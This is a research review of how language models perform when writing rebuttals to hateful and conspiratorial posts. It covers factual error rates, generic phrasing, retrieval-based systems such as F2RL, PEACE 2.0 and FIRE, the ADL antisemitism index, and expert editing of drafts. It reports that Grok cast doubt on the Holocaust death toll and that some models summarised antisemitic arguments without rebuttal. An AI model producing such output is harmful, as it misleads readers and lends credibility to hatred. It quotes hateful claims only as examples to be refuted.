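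The models also sometimes treated unfamiliar facts as false. Lisker and colleagues suspect that the task encouraged this by priming the models for false claims. Many replies stated that extreme weather was not the result of human technology. This is correct if the technology is HAARP, a research station in Alaska that features in many weather conspiracy theories, but without that qualification it sounds like a denial of human-made climate change.

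Generic replies were a wider problem. Llama 3 began 181 sentences with some version of "It's important to". In 52% of cases, GPT-4o responded as if fear or anxiety were the poster's main motive, although the researchers saw that motive in fewer than 5% of the posts. When the models listed the strategies they had used, their lists fully matched the researchers' ratings only about 40% of the time.

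Lisker and colleagues contrast their 10% with the much better result of Costello, Pennycook and Rand, whose fact-checker found one misleading claim and no false ones among 128. The studies may disagree less than they seem to, because the 10% is a share of replies, each of which may contain several claims. With five claims per reply, an error rate of about 2% per claim would be enough to put an error in one reply in ten, and a sample of 128 claims is too small to rule out that rate. With two claims per reply, the rate would have to be about 5%. Lisker and colleagues' models also answered fragmentary posts, while GPT-4 Turbo, in the other study, answered people who had explained their beliefs.

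The study applies only indirectly to hateful claims, because just 17 of its 152 posts contained hate speech, and for those the models were told to condemn the hatred without engaging with the conspiracy theory. They often ignored the hatred instead, or answered it in a friendly tone. No model received evidence, so the study can't show how many of the errors evidence would have prevented.

### Do safety instructions make replies vaguer?

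Vague replies may partly be a side effect of guardrails, the measures developers use to stop models from producing harmful text. Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (*Is Safer Better?*, 2024) tested this on an early version of Mistral 7B that, as far as they knew, had no safety training. This let them add guardrails with a short instruction to respond with care and respect and to avoid harmful or negative content. The model answered 227 messages from a white supremacist forum, and 17 volunteers rated a sample of the replies from 1 to 5.

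| Average rating | With guardrails | Without guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency (amount and logic of the supporting arguments) | 3.04 | 3.38 |
| Informativeness (amount and accuracy of the facts) | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Suitableness (polite, and defends the targeted group) | 4.59 | 4.59 |
| Relevance to the message | 3.62 | 3.86 |

The model's replies were more cogent without guardrails, and this was the only statistically significant difference. They were no less polite, but the replies contained few facts with or without guardrails. Replies written without guardrails still accounted for 41% of stock phrases such as "let's embrace" and "it is important to".

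In one example from the paper, removing the model's guardrails improved its reply only modestly. With guardrails, the model described a racist post as harmful and unethical and called for a more just society. Without them, it replied more directly that the post's argument "is not supported by scientific evidence", but it didn't cite any evidence.

More facts don't necessarily make a better reply. In another of the paper's examples, someone is nostalgic for slavery, and the reply correctly recounts how the United States abolished it in 1865. Bonaldi and colleagues would rate this reply 5 for informativeness and 1 for cogency, because it gives no reason to reject the post's view. Targeting the stereotype behind a message may help. Informativeness averaged 2.33 when the researchers asked the model to do that and 2.05 when they asked it to answer the whole message, though the difference could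 be chance.

This older experiment tested only one small model, and users can't switch off the safety training in current chatbots, so it doesn't show how much guardrails weaken those chatbots' replies. Martone and colleagues found that a later model, GPT-4o mini, was still vague. It overused "it's important to recognize" even when its input included a charity's report.

### What the ADL AI Index measures

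The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, ran a much larger test of commercial chatbots. *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025. The chats covered 37 topics in three areas, which ADL calls anti-Jewish bias, anti-Zionist bias and extremism. The researchers asked survey questions and open-ended questions, held longer conversations, and had the models summarise documents and interpret images.

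| Model | ADL score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Claude | 80 |
| ChatGPT | 57 |
| DeepSeek | 50 |
| Gemini | 49 |
| Llama | 31 |
| Grok | 21 |

The scores measure how well a model recognises and rebuts hateful ideas, not whether each sentence of its rebuttal is true. JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem* describes one test in which researchers gave the models an article that denied the Holocaust and asked for a summary and supporting talking points. A model scored higher if it refused and explained why, which is a good response but requires few facts. Claude's score of 80 therefore doesn't mean that 80% of its statements were accurate, or that a charity could publish 80% of its replies.

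The models did best on survey questions and worst on document summaries. Some summaries presented arguments for theories such as Jewish control of finance without including a counterargument or indicating that the theory was harmful. Someone preparing a rebuttal might well start by asking a chatbot to summarise a hateful article, and this result is a reason to ask explicitly for the article's errors too. Sources can also be a problem. An ADL researcher interviewed in Adler's *You can’t always trust AI to detect and counter antisemitism and extremism* said that one model had answered a prompt about the Holocaust by citing *The Unz Review*, a website that has published antisemitic tropes.

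ADL's own views affect the scores, because it counts anti-Zionism as part of antisemitism. Adler reports that the researchers sometimes took a statement such as "The Jews caused 9/11" and replaced "Jews" with "Zionists". Both versions are false, so a model should reject them however it defines antisemitism. Calls to ban Zionists, which the index also covers, are more contested because people disagree about where political opposition ends and prejudice begins. *Study Finds Large Language Models Struggle with Detecting and Countering Antisemitic Content* (2026) reports that some Jewish organisations criticise ADL's definitions. People who share that criticism will learn more from the results on anti-Jewish tropes, including Holocaust denial, which the models generally refuted better than the other material.

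The companies have since released newer models, so the ranking is out of date. ADL's *Lost in Translation* reports on a smaller test from March 2026, in which all four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok) were worse at rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English. The Jerusalem Post's *ADL* describes Persian answers that avoided the question or partly accepted its antisemitic premise. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in its Persian ones, so a Persian speaker would have to find the evidence for every statement. The test had only eight prompts, several about the war with Iran, so it can't show how large the gap is on other subjects.

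### Answering Holocaust denial

Replies to Holocaust denial need to get historical details right, but models have been better at the main facts than at the details. In *High-Risk Memories?*, Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026) asked three chatbots 74 questions about wartime atrocities in Ukraine, each in English, Ukrainian and Russian. On general questions about the Holocaust in English, ChatGPT and Google's Bard (the forerunner of Gemini) were accurate about 70% of the time. The chatbots did worse on lesser-known events, such as the 1941 pogrom in Lviv. They usually answered correctly about Babyn Yar, the ravine in Kyiv where German forces and their helpers shot about 33,000 Jews in September 1941. However, ChatGPT put the number of Jews killed in that shooting at 30,000 to 60,000.

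The researchers gathered these answers in September 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. The pattern may last longer, since models also invent more references on obscure subjects.

*Misinformation in Chatbot Responses about the Holocaust and Ukraine* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a related audit from the same month. Bard agreed with experts more often than the other chatbots did, at least in English and Ukrainian, but it added false details in more than half of cases, compared with under 20% for the others. An answer that is right about the main point can still contain an error for a denier to pick out.

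Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, tested more recent models on 500 contested events from 45 countries. For each event, the researchers wrote a factual account and a revisionist one that a government or movement had promoted. Five mid-sized models then wrote about the events in 11 formats, and three other models judged whether each text was closer to the factual account. Under neutral prompts, the share of texts not judged closer to the factual account ranged from 11% for Grok-3-mini to 32% for Mistral 7B.

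Models rarely presented the revisionist account as true. Even for Mistral 7B, this happened in only about 4% of the texts that failed, or a little over 1% of everything it wrote. More often, they left out or softened the worst facts, or treated both accounts as equally valid. Ortu and colleagues give the example of describing a genocide as "population displacement during conflict". The phrase isn't strictly false, because people were displaced, but a reader who didn't know the history wouldn't learn from it that there had been mass murder.

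Accuracy also depended on the format, with social media posts among the least factual texts and fact-checks among the most. Replies to hateful claims are usually social media posts, so it may be better to ask the model for a fact-check first and then shorten it. The researchers didn't test this method, and shortening the fact-check could remove the same facts that a post would have left out. Some of the gap may come from the 280-character limit on posts, which leaves less room for what the judges were looking for.

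The judging adds some uncertainty. The judges' majority verdict matched the human raters' verdict on 86% of a small sample, and no professional historians took part in the study. The dataset also covers far more than the Holocaust. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) gives preliminary scores for 17 newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks first with 81 out of 100, but historical accuracy is only one of the certificate's four criteria.

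In May 2025, a user asked Grok, a widely used chatbot, how many Jews the Nazis had murdered. Grok cited the figure of around six million but added that it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence", Futurism reported. Historians have abundant primary evidence, including the Nazis' own records. Grok also condemned the genocide "unequivocally", but that didn't correct its false suggestion that such evidence was missing.

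### What a false detail may cost

Practitioners worry that errors will discredit a reply and the people who post it. In *Automatically Generating Counter-Speech*, an overview for people who work against violent extremism, Rogers warns that factual errors may make counterspeech less effective and recommends that people review every reply.

If a reply about the town's burglaries includes an invented statistic, the poster can ask for the source. When the counterspeaker can't provide one, the argument shifts to the counterspeaker's honesty. The newcomers may suffer too, since bystanders could take a false defence as a sign that there is no true one. Holocaust deniers search for mistakes that they can use to cast doubt on everything else, and a reply that wrongly says 60,000 Jews died at Babyn Yar in September 1941 would give them one.

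These concerns are plausible, but the experiments have measured other things, including whether it helps to include facts at all. In *Just the facts*, the only change that substantially weakened the model's effect on conspiracy beliefs was telling it to persuade without factual evidence and arguments. The effect persisted when the researchers replaced the conversation with a single tailored message, the condition closest to a reply on social media. These results suggest that a vague condemnation misses a chance to persuade, at least with people who believe a conspiracy theory. An experiment by Rabb and colleagues on antisemitic conspiracy theories, with 1,224 US adults, suggests that the same holds for beliefs tied to prejudice.

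Readers may not notice a false detail. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which frontier models argued for or against conspiracy theories. Participants rated the models that argued for the theories as more informative and afterwards reported more trust in AI. If readers of counterspeech are equally trusting, most of the harm would come when somebody exposes the error. Corrections undid the effect of the models' false arguments, so an opponent who corrects a false rebuttal might undo its benefits too, though the study didn't test this.

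Rogers describes an experiment on X by Bär and colleagues in which users posted more hate after seeing model-written counterspeech. The researchers suggest that users recognised the replies as AI-written and reacted badly, which could happen even if every fact were right.

Researchers could directly measure the harm done by a false detail by showing people the same rebuttal with either a correct or an invented figure, then revealing the error to half of those who saw the invented one. They would need to ask about the counterspeaker and the targeted group separately, because an error could damage trust in the counterspeaker without changing attitudes to the group.

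## Does supplying evidence make replies to hateful claims more accurate?

Supplying evidence probably makes replies more accurate, but few studies have tested this directly. When models write from retrieved documents, their replies contain more facts and are less repetitive, and people rate them as more convincing. However, most of the reported gains in "factuality" come from scores that measure how many facts a reply contains or how well it agrees with the documents, and a reply can do well on either measure while still stating something false.

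*Towards Knowledge-Grounded Counter Narrative Generation for Hate Speech* (Chung, Tekiroğlu and Guerini, 2021) presented the first complete system for basing replies to hate speech on an outside source of knowledge. Models at the time tended to write replies that were generic, or plausible but not necessarily true. Later systems use stronger models and differ mainly in where and when they look for evidence.

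### Choosing the rebuttal before the evidence

F2RL is the system that Wang and colleagues illustrated with three replies to a post calling Jews cheap and greedy. It decides what to argue before it looks for evidence:

1. A model writes five short counter-claims, then votes several times on which one best rebuts the post.
2. The model turns the winning claim into five search queries. A search component fetches Wikipedia passages, and a second component keeps the five most relevant to the claim.
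3. The model writes a reply from the post, the claim and the passages.

The researchers trained the model for the last step in two rounds. It first learned to imitate replies that GPT-4o had written and five volunteers had corrected. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the replies that earned a high reward:

reward = *γ* × factuality + (1 − *γ*) × faithfulness

Here *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between the faithfulness and factuality parts. The faithfulness part is the sum of the probability that the reply opposes the hateful post, the reply's similarity to the counter-claim and its average similarity to the evidence. For the factuality part, a program breaks the reply into small facts, such as "the Jewish Federations – raise each year – more than $3 billion". A checker then estimates the probability that each passage supports each fact, and the factuality score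 is the average of these estimates.

This average penalises facts that only one passage supports. If each fact in a reply has full support from exactly one of five passages and none from the others, the reply scores 0.2. With ten passages it scores 0.1, though it is just as true. Adding passages could therefore lower the score even if the replies stayed the same. This could explain why Wang and colleagues found that factuality tended to fall as they supplied more passages, though they may be right that too much evidence makes models hallucinate.

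On three datasets, F2RL scored 0.01 to 0.08 higher on factuality than the same models with retrieval but without the extra training. Its scores were only 0.40 to 0.43, but because they are averages, they don't mean that most of its facts were false. The gain is weak evidence of better accuracy because the researchers tested the system with the same formula they had trained it to maximise.

The human ratings are more convincing. Five annotators scored a sample of 100 replies from 1 to 5 and could use search engines to check the facts.

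| Average human rating | Factuality | Use of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, evidence from memory | 2.97 | 2.78 |
| GPT-3.5, retrieved evidence | 3.56 | 2.67 |
| Llama 3, evidence from memory | 2.67 | 2.56 |
| Llama 3, retrieved evidence | 3.34 | 2.76 |
| Llama 3, full F2RL | 3.61 | 2.89 |

Retrieval accounts for about 70% of Llama 3's gain in factuality, and the extra training accounts for the rest. But a rating of 3 meant only "OK", and the averages don't show how many replies contained an error. The ratings for using the evidence were all below 3.

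One of the paper's examples shows how retrieved evidence can weaken a reply. A post states that all terrorists are Muslims. One counterexample would refute this, and F2RL's reply gives two good ones, the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 and Anders Breivik's 2011 attacks in Norway. But the reply first cites Jamaat ul-Fuqra, which it describes as "an Islamic terrorist organization". That evidence is relevant to the subject, but it supports the post's claim.

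Choosing the rebuttal first also carries a risk when the hateful post contains a true statistic. F2RL prompts the model to write claims that "refute the statement" and then to search for evidence that supports them. If the model responded to the burglary post in the last section by claiming that the police figures are false, the system would search for evidence to support that mistake, and the procedure has no step for checking whether the figures are right. It would be safer to search for the figures before deciding what to argue.

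Wang and colleagues themselves warn that the replies may still contain factual errors, and say that volunteers must check each one before posting it.

### Evidence from the UN and the EU

A system can avoid much of the web's misinformation by searching only documents from trusted institutions. Damo, Cabrio and Villata (2025) collected 32,792 such documents, published between 2000 and 2025, for *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts*. All but 266 came from the UN's digital library, and those 266 came from the EU's law database and its Agency for Fundamental Rights. The collection includes laws, resolutions and surveys, such as a 2024 report on the experiences of Muslims in the EU.

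The researchers divided the documents into about 3.2 million short passages. For each hateful message, the system finds the three closest passages and has a model summarise each in two sentences. The same model, instructed to use the summaries, then writes a reply of at most two sentences.

The researchers compared three ways of finding evidence passages. BM25 looks for shared words. Sentence-BERT and BGE-M3 turn texts into lists of numbers and compare the numbers, so they can match passages that have a similar meaning but different wording. Four models answered 5,003 hateful messages with each method and without retrieval. A language model called JudgeLM then picked the better of two replies, one with retrieval and one without.

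| Share of comparisons won by the reply with retrieval | BM25 | Sentence-BERT | BGE-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 79% | 84% |
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 62% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 56% | 71% |
| Command-R 7B | 50% | 52% | 62% |

Every column used the same collection of documents, so the search method matters as well as the quality of the sources. Word matching barely helped two of the models.

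These results don't measure accuracy, though. JudgeLM's instructions favored replies with more facts as well as accurate ones, and retrieval is bound to add facts. JudgeLM was given the hateful message and the two replies but not the passages, so it had to judge accuracy from its own stored knowledge, which is relatively limited in a 7-billion-parameter model.

Damo and colleagues also asked 26 volunteers to rate 90 replies to ten of the messages. Ten of the replies came from an existing dataset, and the models wrote the other 80, half of them with passages that BGE-M3 had found.

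| | Factuality, without → with retrieval | Judged effective, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.14 → 2.50 | 66% → 76% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.89 → 2.41 | 57% → 73% |
| Command-R 7B | 1.85 → 2.25 | 46% → 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.77 → 2.16 | 42% → 60% |

Under the guidelines, the factuality score measured how informative a reply was on a scale from 1 to 3, based on both the number and the correctness of its facts. In the worked examples, a reply with no new facts scores 1, one with a single correct fact scores 2, and one with several scores 3. A model can therefore raise its score by adding true facts without removing false ones. It is also unclear how to score a reply with three true facts and one invented one.

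Two further problems make these ratings hard to interpret. In the published guidelines, the descriptions of the score levels for factuality and cogency appear to be swapped, although the worked examples fit the right headings. The guidelines also include no instruction for the volunteers to look anything up, so a plausible false statistic could easily have counted as a correct fact.

Damo and colleagues tested for hallucinations by using another model to estimate the probability that the retrieved evidence supported each reply, contradicted it or did neither. For GPT-4o mini with BGE-M3, the averages were 31% for support, 4% for contradiction and 65% for neither. The low figure for contradiction is encouraging, but "neither" covers both a polite appeal for respect and an invented number that the evidence doesn't mention. The researchers acknowledge this and warn against treating the result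 as a direct measure of hallucination.

Their examples include a message that cites banned films as proof that Jews control Hollywood. Without retrieval, GPT-4o mini wrote about harmful stereotypes and Hollywood's "rich tapestry of talent". With retrieval, it compared the message to *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery. The comparison gives readers some history, but neither reply contains a fact about the films or who runs the studios.

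Documents from human rights bodies are probably more useful for answering some hateful messages than others. A survey of discrimination can help answer a broad stereotype, but it is unlikely to show what a particular bill says or how many burglaries a town had. The documents also cover groups unevenly, with 8,040 UN documents filed under women and only 164 under LGBT+ people.

### PEACE 2.0

*PEACE 2.0* (Damo, Petiot and colleagues, 2026) describes a public tool that takes its evidence from the same collection. The tool uses BGE-M3 to find the three closest passages, combines them into one summary and gives it to a model along with the hateful message. Users can see the passages and switch retrieval off to compare the replies.

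Three trained annotators rated each of 100 replies from 1 to 5. Half of the replies answered openly hateful messages, and half answered messages that only implied hatred.

| Average rating, without → with retrieval | Open hatred | Implied hatred |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 2.52 → 4.66 | 2.86 → 4.80 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.64 → 4.68 | 3.22 → 4.94 |
| Specificity | 2.98 → 4.90 | 3.32 → 4.90 |

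These gains are much larger than those in the earlier study, and they suggest that retrieval can fix the vagueness that makes many model-written replies useless. But the annotators did not rate accuracy. The paper reports a "faithfulness" score of 0.61 to 0.65, which measures how similar a reply is to the retrieved evidence. Similarity is a poor test of faithfulness, because a reply can reverse the meaning of its source by changing one word. For example, the summary that said the US drug regulator had "rejected" a vaccine it had approved would be very similar to the original article.

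On a separate measure, the average probability that the evidence supported the whole reply was only 0.15 to 0.18. The tool's replies therefore contain a lot that readers can't trace to the passages shown beside them. This doesn't mean that more than 80% of the replies were wrong, since a good reply also includes arguments and expressions of support that no document would contain.

### Searching only when there is something to check

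Evidence doesn't help much against an insult that makes no factual claim. *Counter with Evidence!* (Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2026) therefore introduces FIRE, a system that sorts hateful messages before deciding whether to search for evidence.

| Type of message | Example from the paper | Web search? |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Immigrants increase crime rates | Yes |
| Stereotype | Women can't handle leadership | Yes |
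| Conspiracy | Jews control the world's banks | Yes |
| Dehumanising | Refugees are parasites | No |
| Non-factual | Muslims are disgusting | No |

For each new message, the system retrieves the most similar of 3,912 examples that people have labelled. A small model uses these examples to identify the type of message and the group under attack, and writes a search query. If the message is one of the three factual types, the system searches the web. A second small model then writes the reply from the first model's analysis, the examples and any evidence found. Each model has 1.7 billion parameters, and the system needs about 4 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 16 for the larger models in the study. That could matter to a charity that wants to run its own system.

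The sorting step is a weak point. The analyst identified the right type for 70.3% of the test messages. The system still searches for evidence if the analyst confuses misinformation with a stereotype, but not if the analyst treats a false claim as a non-factual insult. The categories also have no obvious place for a hateful message based on a true statistic, because the guidelines define misinformation as demonstrably false.

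On 489 test messages, FIRE had a factuality score of 0.969. The best competing model, a version of Qwen 2.5 7B with extra training, scored 0.810. Nath and colleagues describe the improvement as about 12%, but the scores in their table show an improvement of 0.159, or nearly 20% of the competing model's score. Without web search, FIRE's score fell to 0.832.

The score depends on whether a checking model finds support for a reply in the evidence collected for that hateful message. The researchers also scored competing models without retrieval against this evidence, although those models did not have it when writing their replies. They argue that this fairly measures how much models hallucinate on their own. But a reply loses credit for stating a true fact that is missing from the evidence, so the test favours systems that were given the evidence.

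An example reply in the study's own prompts includes a true claim that the evidence doesn't support. The evidence is that American women working full time earned 84 cents for every dollar men earned in 2022, but the reply also mentions Marie Curie's pioneering research on radioactivity.

FIRE's score without search raises another doubt, because at 0.832 it was still higher than any competing model's. The labelled examples in the system's memory may have contained similar facts. The checker may also have accepted general statements too easily. The system doesn't search for two types of message, which made up 48% of the test messages, so it is unclear what evidence the scores for those messages were based on.

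Nath and colleagues audited 100 pieces of retrieved evidence and found that 58% came from institutional or academic sources and 34% from mainstream ones such as Wikipedia. Another 6% came from social media and 2% from sources that looked unreliable. It is reassuring that 92% came from respectable sources, since the open web also contains planted propaganda. But the researchers didn't test whether the sources addressed the claims or whether the replies represented the sources correctly. Xu and colleagues' study of Google's AI summaries suggests that credible sources don't guarantee either.

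Thirty people chose FIRE's replies over those of a specially trained Llama 3.1 8B in 86% to 93% of cases. They judged whether a reply made sense on its own, read well, was relevant and argued effectively, but did not score accuracy separately.

A reply can be factually correct but poorly worded, as in one example that the researchers present as a success. In response to the claim that no Muslims are compatible with any Western society, FIRE cites London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, as a Muslim leader who "has integrated into Western societies". This one counterexample refutes the claim, but Khan was born in London, and saying that he has "integrated" treats him as an outsider.

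### News, web search and hand-picked documents

Institutional reports are authoritative but slow to appear, so other systems add more recent sources. Wilk and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-based Counter Narrative Generation to Combat Hate Speech*, combine a collection of news articles with a web search. Their system, which uses GPT-4o, averaged a factuality score of 0.915, compared with 0.741 for the best of three competing systems. A language model produced these scores too, so they are weaker evidence than human checks.

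Damo and colleagues used JudgeLM to compare their replies with 1,697 from this system, and theirs won 57% of the time. Their system used institutional documents while this one used news and web pages, but the two also differed in their models and search methods. The result is weak evidence about which kind of source produces fewer errors.

*CATCH-ME if you RAG* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it tested the same model, Qwen3 8B, under three conditions. The model answered messages that combined hatred with misinformation using no evidence, hand-picked evidence, or the five passages that an automatic search ranked highest. Hand-picked evidence gave the best results on every measure except relevance to the message, retrieved passages came close behind, and replies without evidence did worst. The paper attributes the exception to outside evidence slightly weakening a model's focus on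 the message.

The small gap between hand-picked and retrieved evidence is good news for anyone who can't pay people to choose documents. Replies written with hand-picked evidence scored 0.895 for similarity to expert-edited replies, and those written with retrieved evidence scored 0.888. But a reply can be very similar to an expert-edited one and still give different figures. The study also measured whether the source text supported the reply. This comes closer to testing faithfulness, but it can't detect an error in the source itself.

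### Ranking systems and scoring replies

Automatic measures that make mistakes on individual replies can still be useful for comparing systems. In *Validating Automatic Evaluation of Controllable Counterspeech Generation*, Zheng, Ross and Magdy (2026) tested this with classifiers, programs that label whether a reply uses facts, denounces the hatred, shows empathy or points out hypocrisy. They ranked six language models by how well each followed instructions to use or avoid these strategies, then compared the classifiers' rankings with those of two human experts.

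Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings, from −1 if they are opposite to 1 if they are identical. For the use of facts, τ was 0.87, which means the classifier and the experts disagreed about the order of only one of the 15 possible pairs of the six models.

| Strategy | Classifier's macro F1 on individual replies | Did its ranking reliably match the experts'? |
|---|---|---|
| Denouncing | 0.85 | Yes |
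| Using facts | 0.82 | Yes |
| Empathy | 0.81 | No |
| Hypocrisy | 0.64 | Yes |

The hypocrisy classifier made many mistakes on individual replies but still ranked the models well, while the empathy classifier made few mistakes but ranked them poorly. Zheng and colleagues conclude that researchers comparing systems should check a classifier's rankings against human rankings instead of relying on its accuracy. They leave open whether this also applies to finding errors in individual replies.

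The finding offers limited support for the factuality scores in the other studies. The label for using facts describes a reply's strategy, not its accuracy, so a reply with the invented claim that Jews donate 100 billion dollars a year would probably still receive it. Damo and colleagues compared JudgeLM's choices with their volunteers' ratings. Both favoured replies with retrieval, but the correlation between them was at most 0.40. Nath and colleagues' raters didn't score accuracy separately, so their preferences can't validate the rankings from FIRE's checker. A charity needs to know how often the best system invents something before posting its replies, and even a perfect ranking wouldn't show that.

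### Checking every sentence twice

Retrieval clearly makes replies more informative, and raters generally find them more persuasive. The best evidence that it also makes them more accurate comes from Wang and colleagues, whose annotators could check facts online but gave each reply only one overall rating. A better test would split each reply into statements and check each one against both the retrieved evidence and the real world.

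Suppose a model answers the post about burglaries using a newspaper article. The article correctly reports that newcomers committed 40 of the town's 200 burglaries, but wrongly says that they make up a third of the population. (The real share is a fifth.)

| Statement in the reply | In the article? | True? | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers committed 40 of the 200 burglaries | Yes | Yes | None |
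| Newcomers are a third of the town | Yes | No | The model repeated its source's error |
| The town has 25,000 residents | No | Yes | Readers can't trace the fact to the source |
| Newcomers are 60% less likely to commit burglary | No | No | The model invented the figure |

If we checked the statements only against the article, we would accept the false population share and flag the true number of residents. Checking only whether the statements are true would not reveal that the model had added a fact its source didn't contain. The remedies also differ, because better sources would fix the second statement but not the fourth.

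Xu and colleagues showed with Google's summaries that comparing statements with sources is practical on a large scale. Checking whether the statements are true takes more work, and people would have to do at least some of it. If 10% of replies written from memory contain a false statement, as Lisker and colleagues' results suggest, and evidence cuts that to 5%, the study would need about 430 replies written from memory and 430 written with evidence to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The human evaluation of PEACE 2.0 had 50 of each, and Damo and colleagues' earlier evaluation had 40 of each.

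The test should also include current models, because most of these studies used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and none used a frontier model from 2026. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes without evidence, which leaves fewer for evidence to correct, but it may also be better at identifying passages that support the hateful claim.

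## What do human experts correct, and how do readers respond?

Experts who revised 324 model-written replies to hateful claims changed about 60% of them. They added missing context, cut stock phrases and split up long sentences. Errors they miss could do harm, because in 2026 experiments, a chatbot's fact-checks changed how much readers trusted headlines even when its verdicts were wrong.

### Twenty-three editors and 324 replies

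Martone and colleagues studied messages that combine hatred with misinformation. They assessed 2,398 fact-checks by hand, kept 427 about claims that people could use to stir up hostility towards a group, and wrote 213 hateful messages based on them. For 108 of these messages, they also found charity reports that answer the same stereotype. GPT-4o mini then wrote three two-sentence replies to each of the 108, using a different strategy each time:

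- **Fact-checker:** the model had the fact-check and fact-checkers' guidelines.
- **Charity:** it had the charity reports and charities' guidelines.
- **Mixed:** it had both kinds of document and a compromise between the two sets of guidelines.

Eleven fact-checkers and 12 charity workers edited the replies, with one editor per reply. They checked each reply against the documents the model had used and marked the passages that supported it.

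| Strategy | Editors | Replies | Changed | Edit score, all replies | Edit score, changed replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checker | Fact-checkers | 108 | 45% | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Charity | Charity workers | 108 | 73% | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Mixed | Fact-checkers | 32 | 44% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Mixed | Charity workers | 76 | 68% | 0.24 | 0.35 |

The edit score is roughly the number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and moves divided by the length of the reply. When the score is above 0.4, editing takes about as much effort as writing the reply from scratch. Fact-checkers changed fewer than half of the fact-checker replies, but they largely rewrote the ones they changed.

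The editors left 130 replies unchanged, or 40%. Martone and colleagues conclude that these didn't need an editor, but fact-checkers left 55% of their replies unchanged and charity workers only 29%. The gap was nearly as wide on the mixed replies. The 40% figure may therefore reflect the editors' standards as much as the quality of the drafts. A second editor might also have changed some of the 130.

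The work took 44 hours, or about eight minutes per reply. Editors most often removed the words "claim" and "false" from the fact-checker replies, because the model kept writing that "the claim is false". In the charity replies, they most often removed "important" and "recognize". Editing also made the replies easier to read, but the edited versions still scored at a university reading level, which is high for a social media post.

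### The Obama example

The reply about Obama's views on immigration, which left out that he was speaking in 2005 as a senator, shows what an expert can add. The draft ended with a moral about balancing security with recognition of immigrants' contributions. A fact-checker made three changes:

| Draft | Edited reply | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No date or office | "When Senator of Illinois, in 2005" | Adds context |
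| Securing the borders "is not a comprehensive solution" | Securing the borders "does not solve immigration management" | Easier to read |
| Moral about successful immigration policies | Deleted | Conflicts with fact-checkers' guidelines |

Nothing in the draft's account of Obama's views was made up. The fact-check rated the quotation in the hateful message true and also included his remark about borders. Comparing each statement in the draft with the source would therefore not have shown that the date and office were missing, and the editor had to notice that a reader would need them.

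Whether the moral was a mistake depends on the guidelines. Fact-checkers don't allow opinions without evidence, and the draft gave none for its view of what makes a policy successful. A charity worker might have kept the moral as support for immigrants and added evidence.

The edited reply has weaknesses too. Obama was a US senator from Illinois in 2005, but "Senator of Illinois" could suggest that he was in the state legislature, where he had served earlier. And without the moral, nothing in the reply defends immigrants.

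### Did editing make the replies better?

Six volunteers experienced in evaluating machine-written text compared 78 drafts with their edited versions. In 99 judgements, they preferred the edited reply 68 times for following the guidelines, 64 times for precise and exhaustive information, and 63 times for naturalness. They agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, and on naturalness no more than chance. Martone and colleagues included only heavily edited replies, so we can't tell from this comparison how much small corrections help, such as fixing one date.

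In a separate survey, 37 people recruited online rated the edited replies as if they were bystanders. The five options ranged from "no attempt made" to "very good".

| Average rating, edited replies | Fact-checker | Charity | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges the factual claim | 3.37 | 2.43 | 3.46 |
| Challenges the stereotype | 2.57 | 2.94 | 3.22 |
| Discourages others from agreeing | 2.88 | 2.71 | 3.13 |
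| Promotes empathy for the group | 1.96 | 2.96 | 2.91 |

The mixed strategy did best overall. It matched the fact-checker strategy on facts, where the charity strategy was weak, and the charity strategy on empathy, where the fact-checker strategy was weak. The paper's conclusion states that mixed replies were significantly better than fact-checker replies at discouraging agreement, but its results show a significant advantage only over charity replies. Agreement between raters was again low.

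The survey didn't include the unedited drafts, so it can't show whether editing made replies more effective. It also didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, since participants only estimated how others would react. Participants were also told that every claim contained misinformation, although the fact-check behind the Obama message had confirmed the quotation. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how well replies handle true statements that people use to support a prejudice.

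None of these measures, including the 60% and 40% figures, shows how often the model got facts wrong. The editors corrected facts, tone and wording in the same pass, so we can't tell how many of the 194 changed replies contained something false. GPT-4o mini is also a small model from July 2024, so a current model might need less editing.

The 44 hours also exclude the time spent preparing the guidelines, documents and messages, which took about five person-months, or roughly 800 hours at 160 hours a month. Some of that was one-off work to build a dataset, but a charity answering a new rumour would still have to find the right evidence or rely on an automatic search to find it.

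### When the fact-check is wrong

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested how 2,159 Americans responded to fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of the chatbot. Participants saw 40 political headlines, half of them true, and said either whether they believed each one or whether they would share it. Some saw only the headlines, while others also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT or by people.

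| ChatGPT's answer | True | Unsure | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The main measure was discernment, the percentage of true headlines that people believed minus the percentage of false headlines they believed. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points. ChatGPT's answers lowered it by 4.5 points, a drop that could be due to chance, even though ChatGPT had identified 90% of the false headlines.

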